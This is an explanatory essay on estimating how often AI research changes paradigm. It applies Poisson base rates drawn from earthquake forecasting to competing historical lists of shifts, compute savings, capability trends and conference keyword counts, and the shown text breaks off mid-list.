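# Estimating how often AI research changes paradigm: base rates from historical counts

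## What a base rate of paradigm shifts is and why forecasters want one

The methods of artificial intelligence research have changed several times since the field began in the 1950s. Researchers once wrote most of their programs' rules by hand. They later turned to programs that learn from data, and most of the field's effort now goes into very large neural networks, including the large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots. A paradigm shift is a change, above a stated size, in the methods and assumptions that guide most work in the field. Some forecasters count these shifts and divide by the number of years they examined to get a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened per unit of time. They use this rate as a starting point for estimating the chance of another shift within a given period, such as the next ten years.

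The base rate matters mainly because researchers disagree about whether human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), requires a new approach. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, regards LLMs as essentially a dead end. In an April 2026 lecture, he argued that machines need "world models", systems that predict how the world will change after a given action, and that human-level intelligence will not arrive within five years (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants a different approach, one that combines neural networks with older, rule-based AI. He considers LLMs useful as groundwork for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025).

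Impressive results from current systems do not settle this, because someone who thinks the present paradigm lacks a necessary part can accept almost any success within it and still hold that view. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. LeCun replied that nobody yet had a fully self-driving car, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

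A popular argument holds that AGI needs a new paradigm and is therefore too far off to worry about. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, grants the first claim for the sake of argument but rejects the conclusion. The conclusion follows only if new paradigms are rare. Needing one is a serious obstacle if they arrive once a century, but a much smaller one if they arrive every ten or fifteen years. Marcus does not claim to know when a better idea will arrive. Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview for *Communications of the ACM*, quotes him: "It could come tomorrow or it might take a decade or more." LeCun does appeal to history, saying that for 70 years AI has always proved harder than researchers thought, but this doesn't show how often new methods appeared.

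Forecasters want a base rate because it gives them a probability, where Marcus gives only a range, and they can use it without first judging whether world models or hybrid systems will work. That is also a reason for caution, since a base rate leaves out everything that specialists know about those approaches.

### The vocabulary, with earthquakes

Seismologists also estimate base rates, with better data than forecasters of AI paradigm shifts have. From records that go back to about 1900, the United States Geological Survey (USGS) expects about 16 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more worldwide in any given year. This base rate is a long-run average, and the count for a single year can be far from it. There were only 6 such earthquakes in 1989 and 23 in 2010, according to USGS's *Why are we having so many (or so few) earthquakes?*.

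A smaller region has fewer events, so the arithmetic is closer to the AI case. *Probability of one or more M ≥7 earthquakes in southern California* (Savage, 1994) starts from eight earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more in 200 years. The count of events, S, is 8, and the window, T, is the 200 years that the record covers. The rate, λ (lambda), is the expected number of events per year. The simplest estimate of it is S/T, which here is 8/200, or 0.04 a year, an average of one earthquake every 25 years.

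A rate is not yet a probability. To get from one to the other, a forecaster needs a model of how events arrive, and the usual first choice is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at a constant rate. The chance of at least one event in t years then follows from the chance of none:

1. Cut the t years into m short slices. Each slice has a chance of about λt/m of containing an event, and so a chance of 1 − λt/m of staying empty.
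2. Because the slices are independent, the chance that all of them stay empty is the product of the separate chances, (1 − λt/m)^m.
3. As m grows and the slices shrink, this product approaches exp(−λt), where exp(x) means the constant e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.
4. Either there is no event or there is at least one, so the chance of at least one event in t years is 1 − exp(−λt).

Engineers use the formula in this form. USGS's *What is earthquake hazard?* works through the example of a "100-year flood", which has a rate of 0.01 a year. The expected number of floods in 50 years is 0.5, so the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39%. For southern California over 30 years, the expected number of events is 0.04 × 30 = 1.2, and the formula gives about 70%. Savage's figure is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23 percentage points either way. The interval is wide because the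 estimate rests on only eight events in two centuries.

The remaining two terms, prior and posterior, deal with that looseness. Nobody observes λ directly, so a forecaster can assign probabilities to several possible rates. These probabilities are called the prior before the forecaster takes the record into account, and the posterior afterwards. USGS's *Earthquake Rates and Probabilities in the United States* describes an earthquake source that produces a large event either every 500 years on average or every 1,500, with equal confidence in each. Those equal weights are a prior, and together they imply an average rate of one event in 750 years. Suppose (this step is an added illustration) that 500 years pass without an event. The Poisson formula gives this a 37% chance if the faster rate is true and a 72% chance if the slower one is, so the weight on the slower rate rises from 50% to about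 66%. The new weights are the posterior, and the average rate falls to about one event in 890 years.

### Four shifts in seventy years

The same steps work for AI once there is a list of shifts. The worked examples from here on use one working list, which covers the window from 1956 to 2026 and contains four shifts:

- expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules from human specialists, about 1980;
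- statistical machine learning, about 1990;
- deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, in 2012;
- large pre-trained transformers, the family of networks to which LLMs belong, in 2017.

The list is an illustration, not a finding, and other people would include more or fewer shifts. With S = 4 and T = 70, the estimated rate is 4/70, or about 0.057 shifts a year. Over ten years the expected number of shifts is 0.57, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.57), or about 44%.

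| Years ahead | Expected number of shifts | Chance of none | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 94% | 6% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.57 | 56% | 44% |
| 20 | 1.14 | 32% | 68% |
| 30 | 1.71 | 18% | 82% |

*Calculations from the working list, with a constant rate of 4/70 a year.*

The 0.57 in the third row is the expected number of shifts in a decade, not a 57% chance of at least one. Under this model, about 11% of decades would have two or more shifts, which raises the expected number without raising the chance of at least one. The average gap between shifts is 17.5 years (seventy years divided by four), but the chance of a shift passes 50% after only about 12 years, because in a Poisson process short waits are common and a few very long ones pull up the average.

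### The choices behind the 44%

Someone who disputes the 44% has three places to press: what the forecaster counted, over what window, and under what model of arrival.

The estimate depends on which events are counted. Five of the eight earthquakes in Savage's record occurred off the San Andreas fault system. When he counted only those, the 30-year probability dropped from 67% to 52%, although neither the ground nor his method had changed. Lists of AI shifts are at least as flexible. Alexander names six landmarks in the development of modern LLMs: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before they answer in 2024. Only deep learning and the transformer also appear on the working list. Expert systems are missing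 from Alexander's list because it traces the ancestry of LLMs, which doesn't include them. If a forecaster nevertheless treated all six landmarks as shifts within the same 70 years, the ten-year chance of a shift would be 58%.

The estimate also depends on the window, even when the list stays fixed. Two of the four shifts on the working list fall in the 44 years before 2000 and two in the 26 years since. The earlier period gives a ten-year chance of about 37%, and the later one about 54%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, also got different estimates from different windows for the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile over about seven and a half years. They got 62% using the three most recent such earthquakes and 56% using fourteen, going back to 1906. Their rule averages over possible rates, so it differs somewhat from the plain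 formula above. A longer window includes more events, but also older conditions and patchier records. The main USGS earthquake catalogue lists more earthquakes in recent years because there are more instruments to detect them, and a history of AI could likewise show more shifts near the present because recent work is better documented.

Two models with the same average rate can give completely different probabilities, so a forecast also depends on how events are assumed to arrive. USGS illustrates this with a site that averages one sizeable earthquake a year. Under the Poisson model, the chance of at least one in any three months is 22%. If exactly one occurs every calendar year, the chance for the last three months of the year is zero if the earthquake has already happened and 100% if it has not. Applied to the working list, a fixed gap of 17.5 years would put the next shift in 2034 or 2035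 and make the ten-year chance 100%.

The Poisson process assumes that the rate of events does not change over time (stationarity) and that one event makes another neither more nor less likely (independence). Stationarity failed in the central and eastern United States, where earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more rose from an average of 25 a year in 1973–2008 to 1,010 in 2015, according to USGS's *Induced Earthquakes Overview*. Aftershocks violate independence. Seismologists remove them from their catalogues before applying the Poisson model, mainly to get the best estimate of the rate of main shocks but also because the model needs independent events, according to USGS's *Earthquake Hazards 201*.

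A renewal model uses more of the record than a Poisson model, because it makes the chance of an event depend on how long ago the last one happened. USGS's *Time-Dependent Earthquake Probability Maps* says that such a model requires the average gap between events, the date of the last event and a measure of how much the gaps vary. The working list has only three gaps between shifts, of 10, 22 and 5 years, which are too few to estimate that variation well. The Poisson model requires only the average gap. Seismologists who doubt that it is the best model still use it as a benchmark for more elaborate ones, and it seems right to use it that way here.

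Alexander ignores the count and uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted some number of years will probably last about as many again. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so he expects an advance of that size in about nine more, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, he expects a wait of about sixteen years, with a 25% chance that it comes within five. The working list and the Poisson formula give a 16% chance within three years and 25% within five, which is fairly close considering how little the two methods share. The methods would diverge after a long period without an advance, because each quiet year lengthens the expected wait under Lindy's Law but not in a Poisson process with a known rate.

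### What the rate does not measure

AI systems can improve a great deal within one paradigm, so a rate of paradigm shifts does not measure how fast AI is improving. Alexander argues that new paradigms have mattered in the past because they let scaling (training larger models with more computing power) continue after an older method had stopped producing better results with scale, and that LLMs have not yet reached that point. If he is right, a decade without a shift could still be a decade of rapid progress. He also expects that if scaling did stall, the leading laboratories would try new paradigms they already have and find one that works within months. This bolder claim conflicts with any constant rate, because shifts would then arrive when researchers needed them, and the historical average would be a poor predictor of when the next one will come.

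A paradigm shift can happen without human-level AI arriving at the same time. ChatGPT, the transformer's first great commercial success, came five years after the transformer, though Alexander attributes most of that delay to scaling up and expects the next one to be shorter. LeCun also distinguishes the two events. He said that researchers might, at most, become convinced over the next five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. In the terms used above, he forecast a possible shift but no AGI in that period.

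Forecasters who want to date AGI itself can count years instead of paradigm shifts. Tom Davidson's 2021 framework, which Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains, treats each calendar year as one trial at building AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. Every trial so far has failed, so the estimate depends much more on the prior than it does with four observed shifts.

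## What counts as a paradigm shift

The term "paradigm shift" comes from Thomas Kuhn, whose 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* described how sciences change. In Kuhn's account, researchers spend most of their time on "normal science", working out the details of a shared approach. They learn the approach largely from exemplars, model solutions that show what a good question and a good answer look like. Over time they meet anomalies, important problems that the approach can't handle. When enough anomalies pile up, the field enters a crisis and moves to a new approach that handles them better.

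In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar applies this account to AI. The typical exemplar of expert systems was the IF/THEN rule, and the main difficulty was getting rules from human specialists. Projects could take years or even decades, and rules that made sense alone often didn't work as intended when combined with many others. Machine learning replaced hand-written rules with labelled examples, such as the records of patients with and without pneumonia. People still had to describe each scan or doctor's note in terms a program could use. Deep learning removed much of that work, because networks with many layers learn their own descriptions from raw images, text and sound.

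Dhar uses "paradigm" loosely, to mean whatever theories and methods a research community accepts as its guide. In *On the Current Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence*, Cristianini defines a shift more strictly, as the replacement of a community's assumptions and values. Researchers often pass these on implicitly, through the success stories they choose to tell. He looks for such shifts in the contents of the longest-running conference series in AI.

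Kuhn's idea that a new paradigm replaces the old one fits AI badly. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, described AI as a "science of the artificial", whose aim is to build something rather than to explain the natural world. Expert systems declined because they became too hard to build and maintain, not because anyone refuted them. Old methods also survive. Game-playing programs, a main interest of AI researchers in the 1950s and 1960s, are still an active line of research. A new paradigm may even absorb its predecessor. In Dhar's summary, each paradigm after expert systems keeps the previous one's data sources and capabilities and adds new ones.

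Dhar gives deep learning and today's general-purpose models essentially the same exemplar, the deep neural network, with pre-training on huge amounts of varied data as the main addition. A strict reader of Kuhn could therefore count deep learning and transformers as one shift, where the working list has two. That would leave three shifts in 70 years rather than four, and the chance of another within ten years would fall from 44% to 35%.

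### Four tests

Since replacement is rarely complete, a forecaster needs some other sign that a shift has happened. There are four usable tests:

- Method: most researchers change how they work.
- Application: new classes of application open.
- Computation: the same performance needs far less computing power.
- Trend: a measure of AI capability starts to rise at a different rate.

The method test is the closest to Kuhn's idea of a paradigm shift and to the definition given earlier. A forecaster could apply it by counting how many conference papers use each method. The result depends on which conferences the forecaster includes. Neural network researchers had their own conference from 1987, for example, so a count limited to older AI conferences could miss much of their work. The counts also don't show whether a method spread because it was better or because it was fashionable, and a shift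 appears in them late, because a new method takes time to reach most researchers.

The application test counts changes that people outside the field notice. Before pre-trained models, a system that learned to predict pneumonia from one hospital's records might not work at a nearby hospital. Dhar calls the arrival of pre-trained models a paradigm shift because they handle many tasks nobody specifically trained them for. But the test misses methods that only make existing applications cheaper, and someone using it can mistake the effects of larger computers or better product design for those of a new method.

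### Measuring savings in computation

The computation test measures savings by the compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If an old method reaches some level of performance with an amount of computation C, the new method reaches the same level with C/f(C). A gain of 10 means that the new method needs a tenth as much computation. The gain may differ between small and large values of C, which matters a great deal for transformers.

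Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models and changed one component at a time. Most changes gave a gain of less than 2. They also compared transformers with LSTMs, a type of neural network common in language research before 2017, at several sizes. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at an easy performance target and 29 at a harder one. Extrapolating these trends gave a gain of about 77 at 2017's typical scale of computation. At 2023's scale, the extrapolated gain was 352, even for an early version of the transformer.

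On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the move from LSTMs to transformers made up 72% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could account for by 2023. Together, that move and a better division of computation between model size and training data made up 88%. They conclude that progress has been more "punctuated" than smooth, with rare changes of architecture between long periods of refinement. This suggests that paradigm shifts are separate events that can be counted.

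However, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the results for 2023 extend the trend by about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% either way, and the same two changes still explained most of the progress. The result is therefore fairly stable if the trends continue, but this test doesn't show that they do. The experiments also left out improvements in training data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes small-scale experiments in which better data accounted for more of the gains between 2019 and 2025 than changes to the models did, though it calls it "naive" to infer that the work on models mattered much less. If better data produced most of the gains, progress may have been more gradual than the LSTM comparison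 suggests.

A forecaster also has to distinguish a paradigm shift from ordinary progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the halving time at two months. Without any single large advance, smaller improvements would add up to a tenfold saving in about two years at the slower pace and seven months at the faster one. So the test works only if researchers can trace the saving to one change.

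The measured gain also depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers that use more computation each year. All of them use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network at a time. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. A forecaster who compares every new model with an LSTM could keep finding large gains long after the shift that produced them.

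### The bend of 2024

The best-known case for the trend test is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two joined straight lines to the record scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The lines join on 8 April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and 15 a year after it. When the analysts resampled the record scores 2,000 times, two lines beat one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the criterion.

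The bend probably came before the first reasoning models were released, though they would be the obvious explanation for it. Reasoning models are LLMs that learn through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to reason at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. The 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

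The dates conflict less than they appear to, because a fit with two joined lines can show a change in slope but not a jump. If scores jumped in September 2024 and then rose faster, the best joined lines could meet months earlier. Epoch AI has since fitted separate lines, using data from September 2026, in which reasoning models gain 14 points a year and non-reasoning models gain 6. The line for reasoning models is already almost 5 points higher on the release date of o1-preview, and the two lines cross in about February 2024 when extended backwards. A jump in September might therefore be expected to appear as a bend in April.

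Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a more direct comparison by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each predicted later results. On three measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on coding tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data.

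Reasoning models probably caused much of the bend, but they may not have caused all of it. Models without reasoning training also improved faster after April 2024. In Epoch's table, the best score among them rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months before then and by 10 points in the following ten and a half months. The early scores are uncertain by several points, so this is only suggestive. Several changes also arrived together, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation spent on each answer. Epoch counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the later trend includes every other improvement made since then, and there is no current group without reasoning to compare it with.

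The trend test also can't be applied to any shift on the working list, because the index starts too late. And it would miss a new paradigm that took over just as progress under the old one was slowing, because the trend line would stay straight. If Alexander is right that past paradigms mattered because they let scaling continue, this may be the usual case.

### Four hard cases

Backpropagation is a method for training neural networks that works backwards from an error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it, so that training can adjust the connections. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams brought it wide attention in 1986. Most AI researchers didn't switch to neural networks in the following years, and no index or controlled comparison exists to settle the computation and trend tests. Backpropagation therefore fails as a shift by the standards of its time,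 but a historian today might well count it as one because researchers still train deep networks this way.

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They clearly pass the application test, since they produce realistic pictures and video from a written description. They changed the methods of image-generation researchers, but not those of most AI researchers. Gundlach and colleagues studied only language models, and a capability index for LLMs is a poor measure of picture quality. Whether diffusion counts as a shift depends mostly on whether "the field" means image generation or all of AI.

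To train a model on human feedback, developers have people compare its answers, then train it to give the kind they prefer. This method helped turn LLMs into usable chatbots, so it also passes the application test. The case that it saves computation is weaker. Gundlach and colleagues say that instruction tuning, a closely related technique, makes models more useful without making pre-training more efficient. Epoch's extended index begins in December 2021, too close to the arrival of chatbots to show whether the trend changed.

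Reasoning models have the best claim on the computation and trend tests. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about 10 times as much pre-training computation to match its reasoning counterparts on mathematics and science questions, with a range of 1 to 100 times. Part of this saving is computation moved from training to answering, since Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasoned at length. Epoch AI suggested that the gain was plausibly larger than the transformer's on these benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 77-fold gain from the transformer at 2017 scale makes that doubtful, though they measured how well models predict text rather than how well they answer questions.

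The method test is harder to apply to reasoning models. Leading companies adopted reasoning training quickly, but they added it as a further stage and kept both the transformer and pre-training. The benefits were also uneven, with essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined and the largest gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer.

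| Case | Method | Application | Computation | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (1986) | No, at the time | Limited at first | Unknown | Unknown |
| Diffusion models | Only in image generation | Yes | Unknown | Not measured |
| Human feedback | Partly | Yes | Probably not | Unknown |
| Reasoning models | At leading companies | Partly | Yes, about 10 times | Probably |

*Judgements from the evidence above. "Unknown" means that no suitable measurement is available.*

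The choice of test can change the forecast. Someone who requires most researchers to change method might add none of these cases to the working list, which leaves the ten-year chance at 44%. Someone who relies on computation or trends would add reasoning models and get 51%. Someone who relies on applications would instead add diffusion models and human feedback and get 58%.

### Shifts inside shifts

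Many of these disagreements are about how large a change must be to count as a paradigm shift. Alexander compares the history of AI to an evolutionary tree. Chatbots share a recent common ancestor, the transformer shares an older one with other kinds of deep learning, and so on back to the first neural networks. A large change such as deep learning contains smaller ones such as the transformer, which in turn contains still smaller ones such as human feedback and reasoning training.

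A rate of paradigm shifts has no clear meaning unless the forecaster states how large a shift must be to count. Let λ(s) be the number of shifts per year that are at least as large as s. As s increases, λ(s) can only stay the same or fall. For example, deep learning was a larger shift than the transformer, so every shift at least as large as deep learning is also at least as large as the transformer. How quickly λ(s) falls depends on how many shifts there are of each size.

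The economist Robin Hanson argues on Overcoming Bias that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, and he expects AI to be no different. He suggests checking this with citations, whose distribution has much the same shape in most research fields. If progress in machine learning depended unusually heavily on a few large advances, its citations should be unusually concentrated in a few papers. Hanson concedes that the check would fail if citations reflect only how advances rank within a field and not their size. Gundlach and colleagues found that one change accounts for most of the progress they measured, which points the other way, but their results cover one kind of model over about a decade. In either case, small advances greatly outnumber large ones, so lowering the size required to count as a paradigm shift can add many shifts to a list.

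The working list mixes shifts of different sizes. If a change must be as large as deep learning to count, the transformer should probably come off the list, which gives the 35% calculated above. If a change as large as the transformer is enough, the list should include every change of at least that size since 1956. It may well be too short by that standard, since it contains nothing between 1990 and 2012 and leaves out backpropagation. Including small recent changes but only large older ones would make shifts seem to be becoming more frequent even if they were not.

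How large a change must be to count as a paradigm shift depends on the question. According to Astral Codex Ten, LeCun's route to human-level AI may still lie within deep learning, so it requires a change roughly as large as the transformer. Marcus's hybrid systems may require a larger change, which would have a lower base rate.

### Which date to use

Even when people agree that a shift happened, they can date it by the first idea, the first convincing result or general adoption. For neural networks, these dates span decades. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described artificial neurons mathematically in 1943. Researchers built simple networks in the 1950s, and Alexander dates networks with several layers to 1967. The convincing result came in 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Most of the field adopted deep learning only in the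 following years.

The choice of dating standard can change the count. Neural networks drop off the list if the forecaster dates them by their first idea, which came 13 years before the window opens in 1956. If the standard is general adoption, the list may omit a shift that has already begun but that researchers have yet to recognise. A forecaster who switches between standards could even count neural networks twice, as an idea in the 1950s and as a success in 2012.

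The working list doesn't date shifts consistently either. It dates expert systems (about 1980) and statistical machine learning (about 1990) closer to general adoption, deep learning to a convincing result, and the transformer to its first publication. This doesn't change the count of four or the 44%, because all four shifts fall inside the window under any of these dates except the earliest one for neural networks.

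The dates matter more for methods that use the time since the last shift. Alexander uses Lindy's Law to estimate a nine-year wait for the next shift, counting from the transformer's publication. The expected wait would be four years if he counted from ChatGPT, which brought the transformer to the public four years ago.

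## The historical record and how many shifts it contains

The working list starts in 1956, when John McCarthy and other researchers held the workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. Since then, seven approaches have arguably changed how the field works: symbolic search, expert systems, statistical learning, deep learning, pre-trained transformers, training on human feedback and reasoning models. They differ greatly in what they replaced and how long researchers took to adopt them.

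### Search and hand-written rules

Symbolic search had no earlier AI research to replace. A search program represents a problem in symbols, such as the positions in a board game or the lines of a proof, and tries possible steps until it reaches a goal. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote in 1955 and 1956, proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work of mathematical logic. According to Dhar's *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, game-playing search dominated the field in the late 1950s and 1960s. The working list does not count search as a shift because it treats search as the state of the field at the start of the window.

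Historians of the field disagree even about this starting point. In an MIT Technology Review article, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, Hao (2019) writes that neural networks dominated the late 1950s and 1960s and symbolic approaches took over in the 1970s. If she is right, the field changed paradigm around 1970 and the working list is missing a shift. Researchers pursued both approaches in the 1960s, and it is hard to say which was larger without counts of papers from that decade.

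Search gave little help with problems such as medical diagnosis, where doctors rely on extensive knowledge of diseases. Expert systems supplied that knowledge as rules. Early ones such as Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections, and Internist, which covered internal medicine, showed that the approach could work. But it was R1 that persuaded companies. This program chose the components for customers' computer orders, and Digital Equipment Corporation began using it in 1980. Dhar dates the expert systems era from the mid-1960s, so about fifteen years passed between the first programs and wide commercial use.

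That era ended gradually, as researchers found that useful systems needed too many rules. The best-known attempt to write them all by hand was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to give a computer common sense. Meanwhile, databases and then the internet gave programs far more data to learn from. Dhar puts the move to statistical learning in the late 1980s and 1990s, while Hao finds that it was complete only by the early 2000s. The move therefore took ten to fifteen years, and the working list's date of about 1990 is closer to its beginning than its end.

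### The return of neural networks

Researchers in the 2000s had several methods for learning from data, including support vector machines, which separate two classes of examples with the widest possible margin, and Bayesian networks, which represent how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another. Only a minority of researchers were interested in neural networks. According to *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao and Li, 2025), many thought neural networks needed too much computation to be practical and disliked their lack of theoretical elegance.

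AlexNet turned researchers towards deep learning in 2012, when it won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by more than 10 percentage points. Vision researchers adopted the method first. In 2013 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded a conference for deep learning, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The two established machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, moved towards ICLR's topics over the following years.

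Before 2017, language researchers mostly used LSTMs and usually trained a separate model for each task. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer as a better way to translate. In 2018, OpenAI and Google each trained a transformer on large amounts of ordinary text, then adapted it to many language tasks with little further training. This probably did more than the original translation scores to change how language researchers worked. The rest of the field took longer, and papers about language models did not surge across the major conferences until 2023.

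A pre-trained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. Researchers had developed training on human feedback by 2017, but its most persuasive result came in 2022, when OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed in November, and within about a year most leading developers offered chatbots trained in a similar way.

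Reasoning models spread faster still. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly through more pre-training. OpenAI's o1 then did much better than earlier models on mathematics and programming, and competitors released similar models within months.

Adoption seems to have sped up, from about fifteen years for expert systems to about one for reasoning models, though these figures describe different groups of people. A dozen companies can change their training methods in a year because a few managers decide to, whereas university researchers moved to statistical learning gradually because each made the change individually.

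### Published lists of shifts

Published histories of AI differ in what they count and in whether the first entry is a change or the situation at the start of the period. Dhar, for example, lists four paradigms, with only three changes between them. Counting all four as shifts over his period of about 60 years would raise the estimated chance of at least one shift in ten years from 39% to 49%. The chances in the table therefore exclude the first entry of each list.

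| List | What it counts | Window | Entries | Changes after the first | Ten-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhar | Paradigms | Mid-1960s to 2024 | 4 | 3 | 39% |
| Alexander | Landmarks on the way to LLMs | 1950s to 2026 | 6 | 5 | 51% |
| Hao | Leading technique of each decade | Late 1950s to 2019 | 6 | 5 | 57% |
| Median Group | Insights behind current AI | Han dynasty to 2018 | Many | Not comparable | Not comparable |
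| Working list | Changes in the methods of most of the field | 1956 to 2026 | 5, including search | 4 | 44% |

*The chances are calculations with a constant rate, using windows of about 60 years for Dhar and Hao and 70 for Alexander and the working list.*

Dhar counts the fewest changes because he begins with expert systems. He leaves out game-playing search, since he regards it as optimisation on well-specified problems. His other three paradigms are machine learning, deep learning and "general intelligence", his name for pre-trained models. If he had begun with search, he would have counted four changes, the same as the working list.

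The earlier calculation counted all six of Alexander's landmarks in Astral Codex Ten and gave 58%. The figure here is 51% because it excludes neural networks, which already existed when his window opens in the 1950s. His count is close to the working list's mostly by coincidence, since he leaves out expert systems and statistical learning but includes the multi-layer perceptron, human feedback and reasoning models.

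Hao names one leading technique for each decade: neural networks, symbolic approaches, knowledge-based systems (which include expert systems), Bayesian networks, support vector machines, and neural networks again. This format nearly fixes the rate in advance, because a writer who looks for each decade's leading technique can find at most one change per decade and will be tempted to find exactly one. Dhar treats Bayesian networks and support vector machines as one paradigm because both learn from examples that people have prepared. Merging them would reduce Hao's count from five changes to four, and the chance of at least one change in ten years to 49%.

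The Median Group, a small research organisation, made a much longer list in 2018. It counts insights, meaning advances in understanding that let AI do more without using more resources. *More Insight Timelines*, a forum post, describes it as a timeline of all the insights required for current AI, and notes that it goes back to China's Han dynasty, about two thousand years ago. It therefore covers the mathematics behind AI as well as AI itself. Dividing the count by two thousand years would give a meaningless rate, since almost nobody was trying to build AI for most of that time. The Median Group's forecasting model avoids this problem by fitting a straight line to the insights since 1945.

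The standard for inclusion is also lower. According to Epoch AI, the model counts discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM. The list would probably include backpropagation and many other techniques that never became the main method of the field. Dividing the number of insights on the Median Group's list by the years since 1945 would give a much higher rate than the working list does, but it would be a rate of less significant events.

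### Counting words in abstracts

Publication records can be used to check these histories because they don't rely on one writer's memory. Hao and her colleagues downloaded the abstracts of all 16,625 papers from 1993 to November 2018 in the AI section of arXiv, an online research archive, and tracked how often certain words appeared. Among the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" grew most.

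They found three shifts: towards machine learning in the late 1990s and early 2000s, towards neural networks in the early 2010s, and towards reinforcement learning in the few years before 2019. The last followed the success of AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that learned partly by reinforcement learning and beat a professional player of the board game Go in October 2015. Three shifts in 25 years would give about a 70% chance of at least one shift in ten years, far above the 44% from the working list.

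The working list has two shifts in the same period, deep learning and the transformer, and only deep learning is among Hao's three. The disagreement over machine learning is only about dates. Reinforcement learning is a more doubtful shift, because it never became the field's main method. The archive is also an uneven sample. As Hao points out, it holds only a fraction of each year's work and nothing from AI's first decades. Many machine learning and computer vision papers go into other sections of the archive, so a change in where researchers post could look like a change in what they work on.

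### Which topics surged

In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) used a larger and more consistent sample of 80,814 papers from the main programmes of five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Three of the conferences cover machine learning in general, one covers language and one covers computer vision. They used software to pick out each paper's keywords, then merged different names for the same topic before counting papers by year.

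The number of papers on two topics rose abruptly. Fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model" through 2022, but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 did in 2025. Papers on diffusion models rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Reinforcement learning grew steadily, from about 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025.

That steady growth mostly reflects the growth of the conferences themselves, which accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. The share on reinforcement learning barely changed, from 5.6% to 6.1%. This doesn't contradict Hao, since reinforcement learning could have jumped in popularity just before 2017 and then held steady. But a topic with about 6% of papers does not guide most work in the field.

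Language models don't clearly pass that test either. The 3,720 papers on them in 2025 made up 19% of the total. Requiring a majority of papers to carry the keyword would still exclude the shift to large pre-trained transformers, but that threshold is too strict because authors often stop naming a method once everyone uses it. The topic "transformer" grew only modestly and irregularly in the same data, even though LLMs depend on transformers. Keyword counts are therefore good at showing when a topic becomes fashionable but poor at showing how many researchers use a method.

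### Can publications give early warning?

Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether a surge can be seen coming. From five past cases, they estimated that a topic surges about two years after it first appears in substantial numbers. They then devised a "signature" with four criteria:

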